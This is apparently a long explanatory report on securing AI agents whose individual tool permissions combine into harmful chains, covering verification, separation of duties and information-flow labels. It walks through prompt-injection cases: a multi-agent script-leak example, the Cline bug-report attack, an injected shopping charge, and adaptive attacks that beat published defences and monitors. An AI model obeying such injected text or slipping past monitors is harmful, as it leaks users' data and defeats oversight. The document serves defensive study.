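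The scanner examined 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers and reported 8,422 dangerous chains, nearly a third of all its reports. Zha and colleagues did not confirm most of these. For a sample of 100 servers, they tried to reproduce the reported attacks in a sandbox and succeeded with 19 of the 20 chains. They then ran the last tool of each confirmed chain without the earlier steps, and none of the 19 caused the harm. This is good evidence that the combination caused it, at least in these cases.

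With only 20 chains, the true share of correct reports could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%. The sample also provides little evidence of how many dangerous chains the scanner misses. The scanner looks only for chains within a single server, so it would not connect a customer database from one vendor to a mail tool from another. The GitHub leak could be within its scope, because one server supplied all the necessary tools.

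A scanner can also report no problems because it could not read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The analyser that read the code caught both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not interpret properly. Running the servers in a sandbox and watching their behaviour exposed all seven JavaScript servers.

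### Testing all the grants together

The remaining way to find rules is to give an agent some permissions and see what harm it can do with them. Testing every small combination soon takes too long. Thirty permissions give 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 sets of four. Testing the sets of four alone would take about 190 days at ten minutes each, and sets of five would still be untested.

A single test of the whole set covers all of these, because any harm that some of the 30 grants make possible is also possible with all 30. If the tester finds a way to cause a leak, the company can use Peñaloza's method to find a minimal set of grants that allows it, replacing the closure runs with actual tests. That takes at most 30 more tests and gives the company a new rule.

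The shortcut works only if the tester reliably finds the harm. Suppose an AI model acting as the attacker finds an existing route in 60% of attempts. Five independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, chance of finding it at least once. But attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the model lacks the information that a web address can carry data out, it will probably miss that route all five times. Using several models and human testers helps because they are less likely to all miss the same routes.

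Adding tools can also change what an agent tries to do. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, models agreed to run a harmful script less often when two unrelated skills were listed than when none were. Giving an agent all 30 grants allows the most harm, but doesn't necessarily make the agent most likely to cause it. The company should therefore also test smaller sets that look suspicious, such as a tool that reads private data paired with one that sends messages.

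Some harms also depend on something being absent, such as an attack that works only while a monitor is switched off. Software engineers handle such cases with combinatorial testing, which uses a small set of tests chosen so that every pair of settings, or every triple, occurs in every possible arrangement. With 30 settings that can each be on or off, eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four arrangements of every pair. Covering larger combinations takes more tests.

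An unreliable tester can also produce a rule that is too narrow. Suppose the company has narrowed the grants behind a leak to {R, W, M, E}. It removes E, and the tester misses the route that R, W and M still provide. The company concludes that the leak needs E and records the rule R + W + M + E gives LEAK. An agent with only R, W and M would then pass review. Before adopting a rule, the company should repeat every test in which removing a grant seemed to prevent the harm. It doesn't have to repeat the tests in which the leak still occurred, because those leaks happened without the removed grant.

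## When safe parts make a safe whole: compositional verification

A test that finds no leak doesn't prove that an agent's grants are safe, because the tester may have missed a route. Engineers who need more certainty try to prove that a system can never do a certain thing. For a small system, a program called a model checker can do this by examining every state the system can reach. Large systems have too many states to examine. Two components with 1,000 states each can have up to a million combined states, and adding a third raises the limit to a billion.

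Compositional verification avoids most of this work. The engineer proves a property of each part separately, then uses a rule of logic to conclude that the whole system is correct. This can work, despite the earlier examples of harmless permissions that became dangerous together, because connecting components is different from pooling permissions.

### The assume-guarantee rule

A run is the sequence of steps a system takes from its start. A safety property, in the technical sense, is a requirement whose violation can always be detected after finitely many steps of a run. "The agent never mails an outsider after reading a customer record" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after the mail is sent can undo the violation. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is instead a liveness property, because after any finite wait the answer might still come.

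Components often behave well only in suitable surroundings, so the engineer has to state what each one assumes about the rest of the system. Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, start from this basic rule for two components, M₁ and M₂:

1. M₁ meets the requirement P in any surroundings that satisfy an assumption A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.
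3. Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together meet P.

Suppose the company in the worked example wants to prove that its job never runs an unsigned script. M₁ is the job, which runs whatever is in a certain folder. M₂ is an approval service, which puts a script in the folder only after a manager has signed it. Nothing else can write to the folder. The job by itself doesn't meet the requirement, since it would run an unsigned script if the folder contained one. The engineer therefore assumes that every script in the folder is signed and proves that, under this assumption, the job never runs an unsigned script. The engineer then proves that the approval service makes the assumption true. Since the folder never contains an unsigned script, the combined system never runs one.

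The model checker has less work to do because the assumption leaves out details that don't affect the proof about the job, such as how the approval service stores drafts or reminds managers to sign. If each component has 1,000 states and the assumption has two, the model checker examines at most 2,000 states for each component instead of a million for both together.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that a suitable assumption always exists if the combined system meets the requirement. In the worst case, that assumption is a complete description of M₂, so using it saves no work. Barringer and colleagues use a learning algorithm to look for shorter assumptions. The algorithm generates an assumption, a model checker tests it, and the algorithm uses each counterexample to revise it.

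### When two components rely on each other

The basic rule runs in one direction, from M₂ to M₁. Letting each component's proof rely on the other's guarantee can give false results. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates the problem with two processes. One repeatedly copies the value of d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both values start at 0.

| Guarantee about c | Guarantee about d | What happens when both processes run |
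|---|---|---|
| c is always 0, if d is always 0 | d is always 0, if c is always 0 | Both stay at 0, as guaranteed |
| c eventually becomes 1, if d does | d eventually becomes 1, if c does | Both stay at 0, so neither guarantee is met |

The circular argument works for "always 0" because whichever process changed its value first would break its guarantee while the other was still keeping its own. "Eventually 1" is not violated at any particular moment, so neither process can be the first to break its guarantee. Abadi and Lamport therefore require each guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than the assumption it depends on.

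Even proofs of safety properties can go wrong when two components act at the same moment. Suppose a payment needs signatures from two managers, who sign simultaneously and will each sign anything. An engineer could "prove" that no fraudulent payment goes through by checking each manager separately and assuming that the other would refuse it. Each proof is valid under its assumption, but both assumptions are false, so a fraudulent payment can go through. Barringer and colleagues give a similar counterexample with two identical processes, and repair the proof rule by adding a check that the two assumptions never both rule out the same bad run.

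### Connecting components and pooling permissions

Safety properties compose in the sense that connecting a second component can remove some of the first one's behaviours but can't add any. This is because a run of the combined system is possible only if each component allows its own part of it. For example, a mail server that never sends unencrypted attachments, whatever its surroundings do, still won't send them after the company connects it to an agent.

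Pooling permissions adds behaviours. An agent with {R, W, E} can make 27 different three-call sequences, and so can an agent with {M, A, J}. An agent with all six grants can make 216, of which 162 use grants from both sets. Every three-call sequence that leads to LEAK or RUN is among those 162. Spera's theorem that safe sets can be unsafe together is about pooling, so it doesn't contradict the assume-guarantee rule.

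The same danger arises if the two agents stay separate but can exchange messages. The agent with R can't send mail, but it meets the requirement that nobody mails records to outsiders only if whoever receives its messages doesn't mail the records either, and the agent with M might. An assume-guarantee proof would expose this problem by failing at step 2. A reviewer who approves an agent because it lacks a permission is assuming something about everyone the agent can communicate with, often without writing that assumption down or checking it.

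### Two systems that leak once connected

Secrecy can fail even when every component is correct and properly connected. Daryl McCullough studied this problem in a series of papers, including *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). A later report he co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives an example with two systems, A and B.

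Each system handles both secret and public messages. A system counts as secure here if whatever public messages an outsider sees are consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

System A can receive and send secret messages at any time. At some point it publishes "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to the total number of secret messages it sent and received before stopping. An outsider who sees "even" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A could always have sent one more secret message and changed the result. System B works the same way, except that it receives the "stop" signal instead of sending it, and it is also secure by itself.

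Now suppose an engineer connects them so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A sends its "stop" to B. Every secret message between them raises both counts by one, while a secret message from outside raises only one count.

| Secret messages between A and B | Secret messages from outside to A | A publishes | B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 4 | 0 | even | even |
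| 3 | 1 | even | odd |
| 4 | 1 | odd | even |

If the two announcements differ, the outsider knows that at least one secret message came from outside. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues warn that combining several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one.

### A stronger condition that composes

McCullough proposed a stricter condition, restrictiveness, which he describes in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990). It divides a system's internal state into a secret part and a public part. Roughly, a system is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

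- It accepts any input at any time.
- Secret inputs never change the public part of its state, and public inputs change that part in the same way whatever the secret part contains.
- The secret part has no effect on which public outputs the system can produce next.

System B fails the second condition. If a secret message arrives just before "stop", B has no time to send a balancing message, so the secret input determines what B publishes.

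Restrictiveness composes because two copies of a connected system can keep producing the same public outputs when they receive the same public inputs but different secret ones. The public parts of their states start out the same. Whenever a component in one copy produces a public output, its counterpart in the other can produce the same output. The component that receives it then gets the same public input in both copies, so the public part of its state also stays the same. This can continue however long the copies run, so an outsider can't tell which secrets went in.

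The theorem also covers unverified programs. Brackin and colleagues show that an untrusted program can't leak secrets if it only receives data at or below its own secrecy level and only sends data at or above that level. The company could run its office agent this way, treating everything the agent writes as confidential. The agent could read customer records and copies of web pages, but it couldn't mail a supplier or even request a page itself, since the request might carry data out.

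Much of the difficulty comes from feedback, in which a system's output affects its own later input, as when A and B exchange messages. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that a basic form of secrecy composes when there is no feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared four secrecy properties. All four still hold when one system passes data to another and gets nothing back, but only two are sure to hold when there is feedback. This is discouraging for AI agents, which read the result of one tool call before choosing the next.

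### Secrecy depends on sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* why secrecy behaves differently from safety. One can judge a safety property by looking at each run separately, but whether a run reveals a secret depends on what other runs were possible. They call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

In their example, a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Someone who sees a 1 can't tell whether it is the secret. A programmer then replaces this program with one that always outputs the secret bit. The old program could have done everything the new one does, so the new one satisfies every safety property the old one did. But it reveals the secret, because the runs that concealed it are no longer possible.

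The same thing happens to A and B. By itself, A could hide a secret input by sending a secret message after it, so that its published result was the same as if neither had occurred. Once A is connected to B, that balancing message also changes B's count, so the two announcements differ. The runs that concealed the input are no longer possible. Composition only removes behaviours, which is why it preserves safety properties and also why it can destroy secrecy.

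Tools can check some hyperproperties by comparing runs in pairs, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the methods. A company can often use a stricter safety property instead. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids a system from writing to the network after reading from a file. A monitor can enforce this rule by checking a single run, but it will also block many harmless messages.

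### Universal composability in cryptography

Cryptographers have a strong composition theorem that covers secrecy. It comes from universal composability, an approach Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. The designer first describes an ideal service run by a perfectly trustworthy third party. For a sealed-bid auction, this party would collect the bids and announce only the winner. The real protocol has to do the same job without the third party, by exchanging encrypted messages.

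The protocol is secure if no outside observer can tell it apart from the ideal service. The observer is any efficient program that chooses the participants' inputs, sees their outputs and communicates freely with the attacker. In the ideal version, a program called a simulator takes the attacker's place. It must produce everything the attacker would have shown the observer, using only what the ideal service reveals. If it succeeds, the real protocol reveals nothing more to the attacker than the ideal service does.

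A larger system that is secure with the ideal service is then also secure with the real protocol. If the replacement made a noticeable difference, an observer could imitate the rest of the larger system and use that difference to tell the protocol from the ideal service, which the proof has already ruled out. The observer stands for everything else that might be running, so the designer doesn't have to know what else is running.

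This guarantee is hard to achieve. Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed in 2001 that two parties can't build even a digital sealed envelope to this standard without outside help, such as a random string that both trust. Protocols that meet the standard often need more computation and longer proofs. The basic theorem requires the protocol to share no internal state with other protocols. The designer must also describe the ideal service exactly, which is possible for an auction but much harder for an office agent that answers mail helpfully.

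### Proving tools safe against an arbitrary caller

To apply the assume-guarantee rule to an AI agent, a company has to state an assumption about the language model that holds in every run. Nobody has a specification of the model that would support a proof, and test results don't provide one. In the July 2026 test of Anthropic's coding agent, all 720 attacks failed, but even if the attacks were independent, this result is compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 0.4%.

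The sound method is to assume nothing about the model except that it can act only through its tools. In the proof, the engineer replaces the model with an arbitrary caller that can make any permitted calls, in any order and with any contents. If this caller can't make the tools violate the requirement, neither can the agent, because the caller can do everything the agent can. The proof still holds if an attacker takes control of the agent through prompt injection or if the company switches to a more capable model.

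For example, the company could set the office agent's mail tool to block mail to outside addresses once the agent has read a customer record.

| Has the agent read a record? | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Read a record | Allowed, and the answer becomes "yes" |
| No | Send mail outside | Allowed |
| Yes | Read a record | Allowed |
| Yes | Send mail outside | Refused |

These four cases are enough to prove that the agent never mails an outsider after reading a record, however many calls it makes. The agent can mail an outsider only while the answer is "no", and once the answer is "yes", it never changes back.

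The proof covers only the tools and routes the engineer described. If the agent can put data in a web request, the lock has to block those requests too. A colleague might also paste the agent's summary into an email. If the lock resets each morning while the agent keeps its notes, the agent can read a record on Monday and mail it on Tuesday.

The method also rejects many configurations that would probably be fine. Without the lock, it rejects an agent with R and M, because an arbitrary caller can leak a record without a malicious web page telling it to. The lock makes R and M provably safe together, but it prevents the agent from looking up a customer's order and mailing the customer an answer.

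A narrower tool can restore some of that usefulness. The company could replace M with a tool that fills in a fixed template from one customer's record and sends it only to the address in that record. Any caller could still send customers unnecessary mail, but unless it could change the addresses, it couldn't send one customer's data to another. The agent could no longer write replies in its own words, though, because free text could contain anything it had read. Systems that label data while the agent runs can allow more than a single lock does, because they track individual pieces of data.

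### Verification of agent policies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tried to verify the language model's own decisions in simple settings. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a model checker for tasks in which the language model chooses each action from the current state alone, so the checker can treat it as a fixed table that maps states to actions. An office agent's choices depend on all the mail and web pages in its context, so its table would be far too large to build.

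The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes an approach much closer to the arbitrary caller. The approach represents the model as a source of unpredictable choices inside a formally specified system, so that engineers can prove properties of the tools, the memory and the steps that require a person's approval. But none of the studies in the survey applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software projects that take hundreds of actions.

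The survey also covers systems in which one language model reviews another's plans. One of these caught up to 90% of the faulty plans (its recall) and reached 100% precision, meaning that it raised no false alarms. These are good results for a filter, but they don't prove that a plan is safe. An attacker can keep trying until a faulty plan gets through, and according to the survey, a model that writes an unsafe plan may also justify it when asked to review it.

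Checking each call as the agent makes it is much easier than proving something about every possible run. A monitor only has to follow one run, and because any violation of a safety property occurs within a finite number of steps, the monitor can block the call that would complete it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates such monitors on about 36,700 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents, and 483 recorded attack chains from another benchmark, STAC. The harm in these cases is seldom visible in a single call. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the agent found the payee's details, or a deletion because nobody approved it. Using recordings makes tests on this scale easier to run, but a recording can't show what an agent would have tried next if the monitor had blocked a call.

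*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further by proving that the monitor itself is correct, in that its decisions match a separate definition of what the policies mean over time. The policies are written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, and the monitor examines each call before the tool carries it out. In one example, an injected instruction tells a shopping agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The monitor refuses the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the charge and the card isn't on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer and makes a corrected call, which the monitor allows.

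When *LEANGUARD* refuses a call, it can search for a similar one that the policy allows and supply a proof of compliance, without involving the model. Even with this proof, a leak can get through if the policy is missing a rule.

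## Separation of duties: dividing permissions among people and agents

Separation of duties means dividing permissions so that no one party holds everything a forbidden outcome requires. Monitoring, by contrast, leaves the dangerous permissions with one agent and checks how it uses them. Bookkeepers separated duties long before computers. A cashier who also keeps the ledger can pocket the cash from a sale and leave the sale out of the books. If someone else keeps the ledger from the receipts, the cash will fall short of what the books show. The cashier can still steal, but now needs the bookkeeper's help to hide the theft.

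In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder brought the rule into computing under the name "separation of privilege". They credited Roger Needham with the observation that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because different people, organisations or programs can each hold a key. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

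In their 1987 paper on commercial security, David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties one of two main defences against fraud and error. A computer can check whether its records agree with each other, but not whether the goods arrived. If one person orders the goods, another matches the invoice, a third inspects the delivery and a fourth authorises payment, several people who know different things have a chance to catch a false record.

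### The formal rule

A company may not be able to spare four people for every purchase. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines a more flexible rule. A policy lists the n permissions that a task needs and sets a number k. The policy holds if no group of k − 1 users has all n permissions between them, so the task always takes at least k people. In the paper's purchasing example, one policy requires at least three people for the four steps, and another prevents anyone from both ordering and paying.

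| Person | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, finance | Inspect goods, pay |
| Bob | Accounting, quality | Match invoice, order |
| Carl | Engineering | Order |

Nobody here can both order and pay. But Alice and Bob together have all four permissions, so two people can complete a purchase and the first policy fails.

Once somebody points to Alice and Bob, anyone can confirm the violation. Proving that no such group exists is harder, because a checker must rule out every group of k − 1 people. Li and colleagues prove that this task is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Their proof uses the set covering problem, which asks whether B sets chosen from a given collection together contain every item on a list. They turn each set into a user and each item into a permission, and let k be B + 1. The policy then fails exactly when B of the sets cover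 the list, so a fast policy checker would also solve every set covering problem quickly.

The theorem matters little when k is small. A company with 1,000 employees has to check 1,000 individuals for k = 2 and 499,500 pairs for k = 3. For k = 11, it would have to check about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, but few tasks need eleven people.

Li and colleagues assume that holding some permissions never yields another. This is false for the office agent, because RUN gives it R and M. If a policy only forbids holding all of R, W and M, an agent with W, E, A and J complies but can still reach LEAK. The company should therefore compute the closure of each group's pooled permissions and check whether it contains LEAK.

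### Mutually exclusive roles

Many companies assign permissions to roles, such as "warehouse" or "finance", and assign the roles to employees. They usually separate duties by declaring certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may have both. A program can check this quickly because it can check each employee separately. In the purchasing example, making warehouse, accounting and finance mutually exclusive ensures that three people take part. Excluding finance from both engineering and quality keeps ordering separate from payment.

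Exclusions only approximate the policy, because they restrict combinations of roles, while the harm depends on combinations of permissions. Suppose the company in the worked example creates the roles of writer (E), approver (A) and operator (J), and makes writer and approver mutually exclusive. Later, an administrator lets operators approve urgent fixes. An employee who is both a writer and an operator now has E, A and J without breaking any exclusion.

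Li and colleagues show that verifying whether a set of exclusions enforces a policy is also coNP-complete, even if every exclusion concerns just two roles and the policy only forbids one person from doing the whole task alone. Several roles may supply the same permission, so a program looking for a violation has to pick a role for each permission without picking two that exclude each other. This search is a form of the satisfiability problem, for which existing software often works well. However, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), who studied a newer model called next-generation access control, found that real examples of mutually exclusive attributes made their own algorithm perform close to its worst case.

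To find out whether any employee can do the whole task today, the company only needs to check each employee's permissions. Verifying the exclusions is harder because it also covers every future assignment of roles.

### Rules that depend on the past

The policies above are static, meaning they limit which permissions a person may hold. A dynamic policy limits what a person may do with a particular item. For example, everyone in a purchasing department might have permission to order and to pay, but the system records who placed each order and stops that person from paying for it. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy from commercial practice and report that a system can enforce it efficiently.

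Static policies can fail when permissions change. For example, an office agent could edit a script, give up its editing permission, and later use an approval permission to approve its own edit. Li and colleagues suggest clearing unfinished tasks before revoking a permission, or keeping a history of those tasks.

Some systems only stop a person from using two exclusive roles in the same session. This doesn't separate duties, because the person can log out and log back in with the other role. It can still limit the damage from an accident in a single session.

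Under the Chinese Wall policy, what a person may access depends entirely on what they have already accessed. Brewer and Nash describe it in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) for financial analysts, who see clients' confidential plans and must not advise those clients' competitors. The policy groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening one oil company's files, the analyst may not open any other oil company's, but may still open any bank's.

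Two analysts can defeat this rule without either opening a forbidden file. Suppose one has permission to read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and the other has permission to read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid an analyst to write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential data. This is very restrictive because, as Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, a user can get write access to only one object, and only early on.

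The policy also affects staffing. A firm that covers five car makers needs at least five analysts, one for each. If all five also open Oil Company A's files, none of them can open Oil Company B's, and the firm must hire a sixth.

Brewer and Nash insist that the wall must apply to the person, not to each program the person uses. Otherwise an analyst could open rival companies' files by using two programs. With AI agents, it is less obvious what should count as one person. Two agents with separate accounts but a shared notebook should probably count as one, since whatever either has read may be available to both.

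### Dividing six grants between two agents

Suppose the company replaces its office agent with two agents and gives each grant to exactly one of them. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to do this. Neither agent is unsafe alone if the division splits both the triple R, W and M and the triple E, A and J between the agents. Each triple has eight possible assignments, two of which give all three grants to the same agent. That leaves six for each triple, so 6 × 6 = 36 of the 64 divisions leave neither agent unsafe alone.

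The number depends on the same assumptions as before:

| Assumption | Divisions that pass |
|---|---|
| The company's original rules | 36 |
| R and M are enough for LEAK | 24 |
| R is enough for LEAK with either W or M | 12 |
| The agents pass messages and act for each other | 0 |

In the last row, either agent can in effect use all six grants, so dividing them protects nothing.

Even without that assumption, some of the 36 divisions are weak. In 12 of them, one agent both writes and approves the scripts and the other only starts the job, so nobody checks the scripts unless the second agent reads them first. The company should also require that E and A go to different agents, which leaves 24 divisions.

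One of these gives R, A and J to agent 1, and W, M and E to agent 2. It can fail as follows:

1. Agent 2 reads a web page with hidden instructions. It writes a script that mails out the customer records, with a comment claiming that the security team has already approved it.
2. Agent 1 reads the script in order to review it, believes the comment and approves.
3. Agent 1 starts the job, which reads the records and mails them to the attacker.

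The script carried the attacker's text from one agent to the other, even if the company had blocked all messages between them. Swapping E and A doesn't solve the problem, because agent 1 might then include real customer records in a script as test data, and agent 2, which has M, would read them during its review. Whenever one agent reviews another's work, the review creates a channel between them. The company can narrow this channel, for instance by removing comments before the review, but can't close it, because the reviewer has to see the work.

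This problem affects LLM agents as well as scripts. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to others through their ordinary communication. It concludes that collaboration "is not automatically a safeguard".

### Whether both keys fail together

Requiring two approvals is much safer than requiring one only if a single mistake or deception is unlikely to produce both. Suppose an agent approves 10% of malicious scripts. If a second agent has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently, both will approve 1% of malicious scripts (10% × 10%). If the second agent is a copy of the first and the same scripts fool both, the figure stays at 10%.

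Most pairs would fall somewhere between these extremes. For two reviewers with the same error rate p, whose errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both approve is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each reviewer errs with probability p = 0.1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err on the same case 5.5% of the time. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts the error rate by less than half, while an independent reviewer would cut it tenfold, to 1%.

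Dividing duties between people gives some protection because a clerk who wants to steal has to find a partner, propose a crime and trust the partner not to report it. Two copies of a model that read the same text in similar circumstances may well make the same choice without having to agree on it.

An attacker can also look for text that fools both. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (discussed in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). By repeatedly adjusting each attack, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. An average error rate of 10% would therefore be little reassurance if an attacker can keep trying.

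Using models from different developers helps only if they fail on different inputs. In Xie and colleagues' test of endorsed skills, requiring both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to agree would have prevented only about 3.5% of the harmful installations. Requiring agreement from a better reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, would have prevented about three-quarters of them.

Whether separate models reduce risk also depends on how the company connects them. A critic whom Willison (2025) quotes on prompt injection dismisses separate models with the words "Double the attack surface." The objection is fair if either model can do the harm alone, since two models that each fail independently 10% of the time have a 1 − 0.9², or 19%, chance of at least one failure. It is less convincing if both must approve, because adding a second required approval can't by itself let through anything the first would have stopped.

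Evidence on human reviewers is also mixed. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, who ran both trading and settlement at its Singapore futures business, used his control of the records to hide his losses. The case shows what can happen when duties aren't separated, but not how much fraud separation prevents, because nobody can count the frauds that people decided not to attempt.

The test of 1,053 paid developers, of whom 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command, comes closer to measuring an inattentive second approver. According to Willison, Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of the same commands. If the developers' mistakes were independent of the check's, requiring both approvals would reduce the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11% to about 9.5%. However, the developers saw the dangerous command among many routine requests. A manager who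 signs three large payments a week, and will have to answer for them, might be much more careful.

These results are only indirect evidence about separation of duties between AI agents. A direct test would give six grants to one agent, split the same six between two copies of one model, split them between two different models, and run the same attacks on each arrangement. No published experiment appears to have done this.

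### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a related idea to a single agent and its supervisor. Without supervision, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state, such as by editing a file, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule extends the lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft, to other harmful actions.

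Meta gives the example of an agent that reads and answers email. Its developer could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each option removes one property. An agent may also change its pair of properties during a session if this breaks the attack path. For instance, it could browse the web first and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

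The limit applies to each session separately, so saved notes can undermine it by carrying untrustworthy input into later sessions. If an agent takes notes in a session that includes untrustworthy input, the company must classify those notes as untrustworthy input in later sessions.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it can write only to systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

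The reply is consistent, but it makes the rule depend on how well the developer identifies sensitive systems. In *Clinejection* (2026), Willison describes an attack on Cline, a coding tool, that began with instructions in the title of a bug report. An agent that sorted the reports read the title, and the attack led to compromised production releases. A reviewer who knew only the agent's task could easily have decided that it had no access to anything sensitive.

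Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the agent's user. In the AISI incident, the agents used their internet access against strangers. Prompt injection didn't cause that incident, so Meta's rule didn't fail there. But an attacker who hijacked an agent with the same access could harm the same strangers, even if the agent had no access to anything that mattered to its user.

Meta's rule and the company's rules also differ on many sets of grants. Suppose W counts as untrustworthy input, R as sensitive access and M as external communication, while E, A and J each count as both sensitive access and the power to change state. Meta's rule then permits 35 of the 64 sets without supervision. Four of these contain E, A and J, so the agent could write, approve and run its own code. Meta doesn't claim that the rule prevents this, since it presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and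 says it doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also requires supervision for 18 of the company's 49 safe sets, including that of an agent that only reads web pages and edits scripts.

### The cost in useful work

Supervision takes people's time, and frequent requests for approval can make them careless. Meta concedes that its rule doesn't fit some of the most wanted uses well, such as background work where stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Removing a property also limits what a product can do, as Willison reports of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which restricts the outside requests ChatGPT can make. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode for people at elevated risk rather than for everyone.

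Dividing duties can also stop work when somebody is absent. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2009), in *Resiliency policies in access control*, study how to combine separation of duties with the ability to keep working. If one clerk enters payments and another approves them, payments stop when either is ill. With two clerks in each role, any one of the four can be away and still nobody can make a payment alone. But the number of pairs who could collude rises from one to four.

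## Limiting combinations while the agent runs

The company can leave all six grants with one agent, rather than divide them, and have software allow or block each call. An agent with both E and A could then edit one script and approve another, but not approve its own edit. The decision can depend on what the agent has already done, as in the Chinese Wall policy, or on where the data in a call came from.

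The lock that blocks outside mail once the agent has read a customer record is crude because it also stops harmless mail. Information-flow labels allow finer distinctions. They are marks attached to data that record where it came from or where it may go, and they stay with the data as it is processed.

### Labels that follow the data

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives labels a mathematical structure called a lattice. Every file, variable and user belongs to a security class, and a relation specifies whether information may flow from one class to another. In one example, a class is a set of properties, such as medical, financial and criminal. Data may flow only to a place whose class includes all of the data's properties. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the properties of both.

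Suppose the office agent can also read the payroll file, and it summarises that file together with a customer record.

| Step | Label or decision |
|---|---|
| Read a customer record | {customer} |
| Read the payroll file | {payroll} |
| Summarise both | {customer, payroll} |
| Send the summary to the finance director, cleared for both | Allowed |
| Send it to an account manager, cleared for {customer} | Refused |
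| Send it to an outsider, cleared for neither | Refused |

Denning pointed out that if every step obeys the flow relation, every sequence of steps does too, because a policy that allows flows from A to B and from B to C must also allow a flow from A to C. A chain of allowed steps can't deliver data anywhere the policy forbids sending it directly. The company's grants lack this property, which is why harmless ones could add up to LEAK.

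The guarantee depends on catching every flow, and information can flow without being copied. Denning discusses a short program with a secret yes-or-no value, a, and two public flags, b and c, which both start at "no". If a is "no", the program sets c to "yes". Then, if c is "no", it sets b to "yes". The system updates a value's label only when a step changes that value.

| Secret a | c after the first step | b after the second step |
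|---|---|---|
| yes | no, public | yes, public |
| no | yes, secret | no, public |

In both cases b ends up equal to a but keeps its public label, because the information passed through a step that didn't run. Denning's solution was a compiler that examines the program before it runs and raises the label of everything a skipped step could have changed.

An agent that chooses its calls one at a time has no such program to examine. It could follow a hidden instruction to mail "good morning" to an outsider only if a customer owes money. The message would reveal the debt even though it contains nothing from the customer's record.

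*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well two systems detect influence of this kind. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, caught 37 of 40 cases in which data affected the agent's choice of action. Fides, Microsoft's labelling system for agents, caught 17. In 140 cases where no restricted data had flowed, Fides raised false alarms in 94 and NeuroTaint in one. But in 14 harmless cases where the sources overlapped in topic, NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 and Fides in nine.

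### A budget of destinations

A single secrecy level is awkward when data may go to some places but not others. In ChainCaps, Jiang and colleagues instead give each value a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach, such as the user's screen, a folder or one web address. When a tool t combines values x₁ to xₖ into a result y, the result's budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

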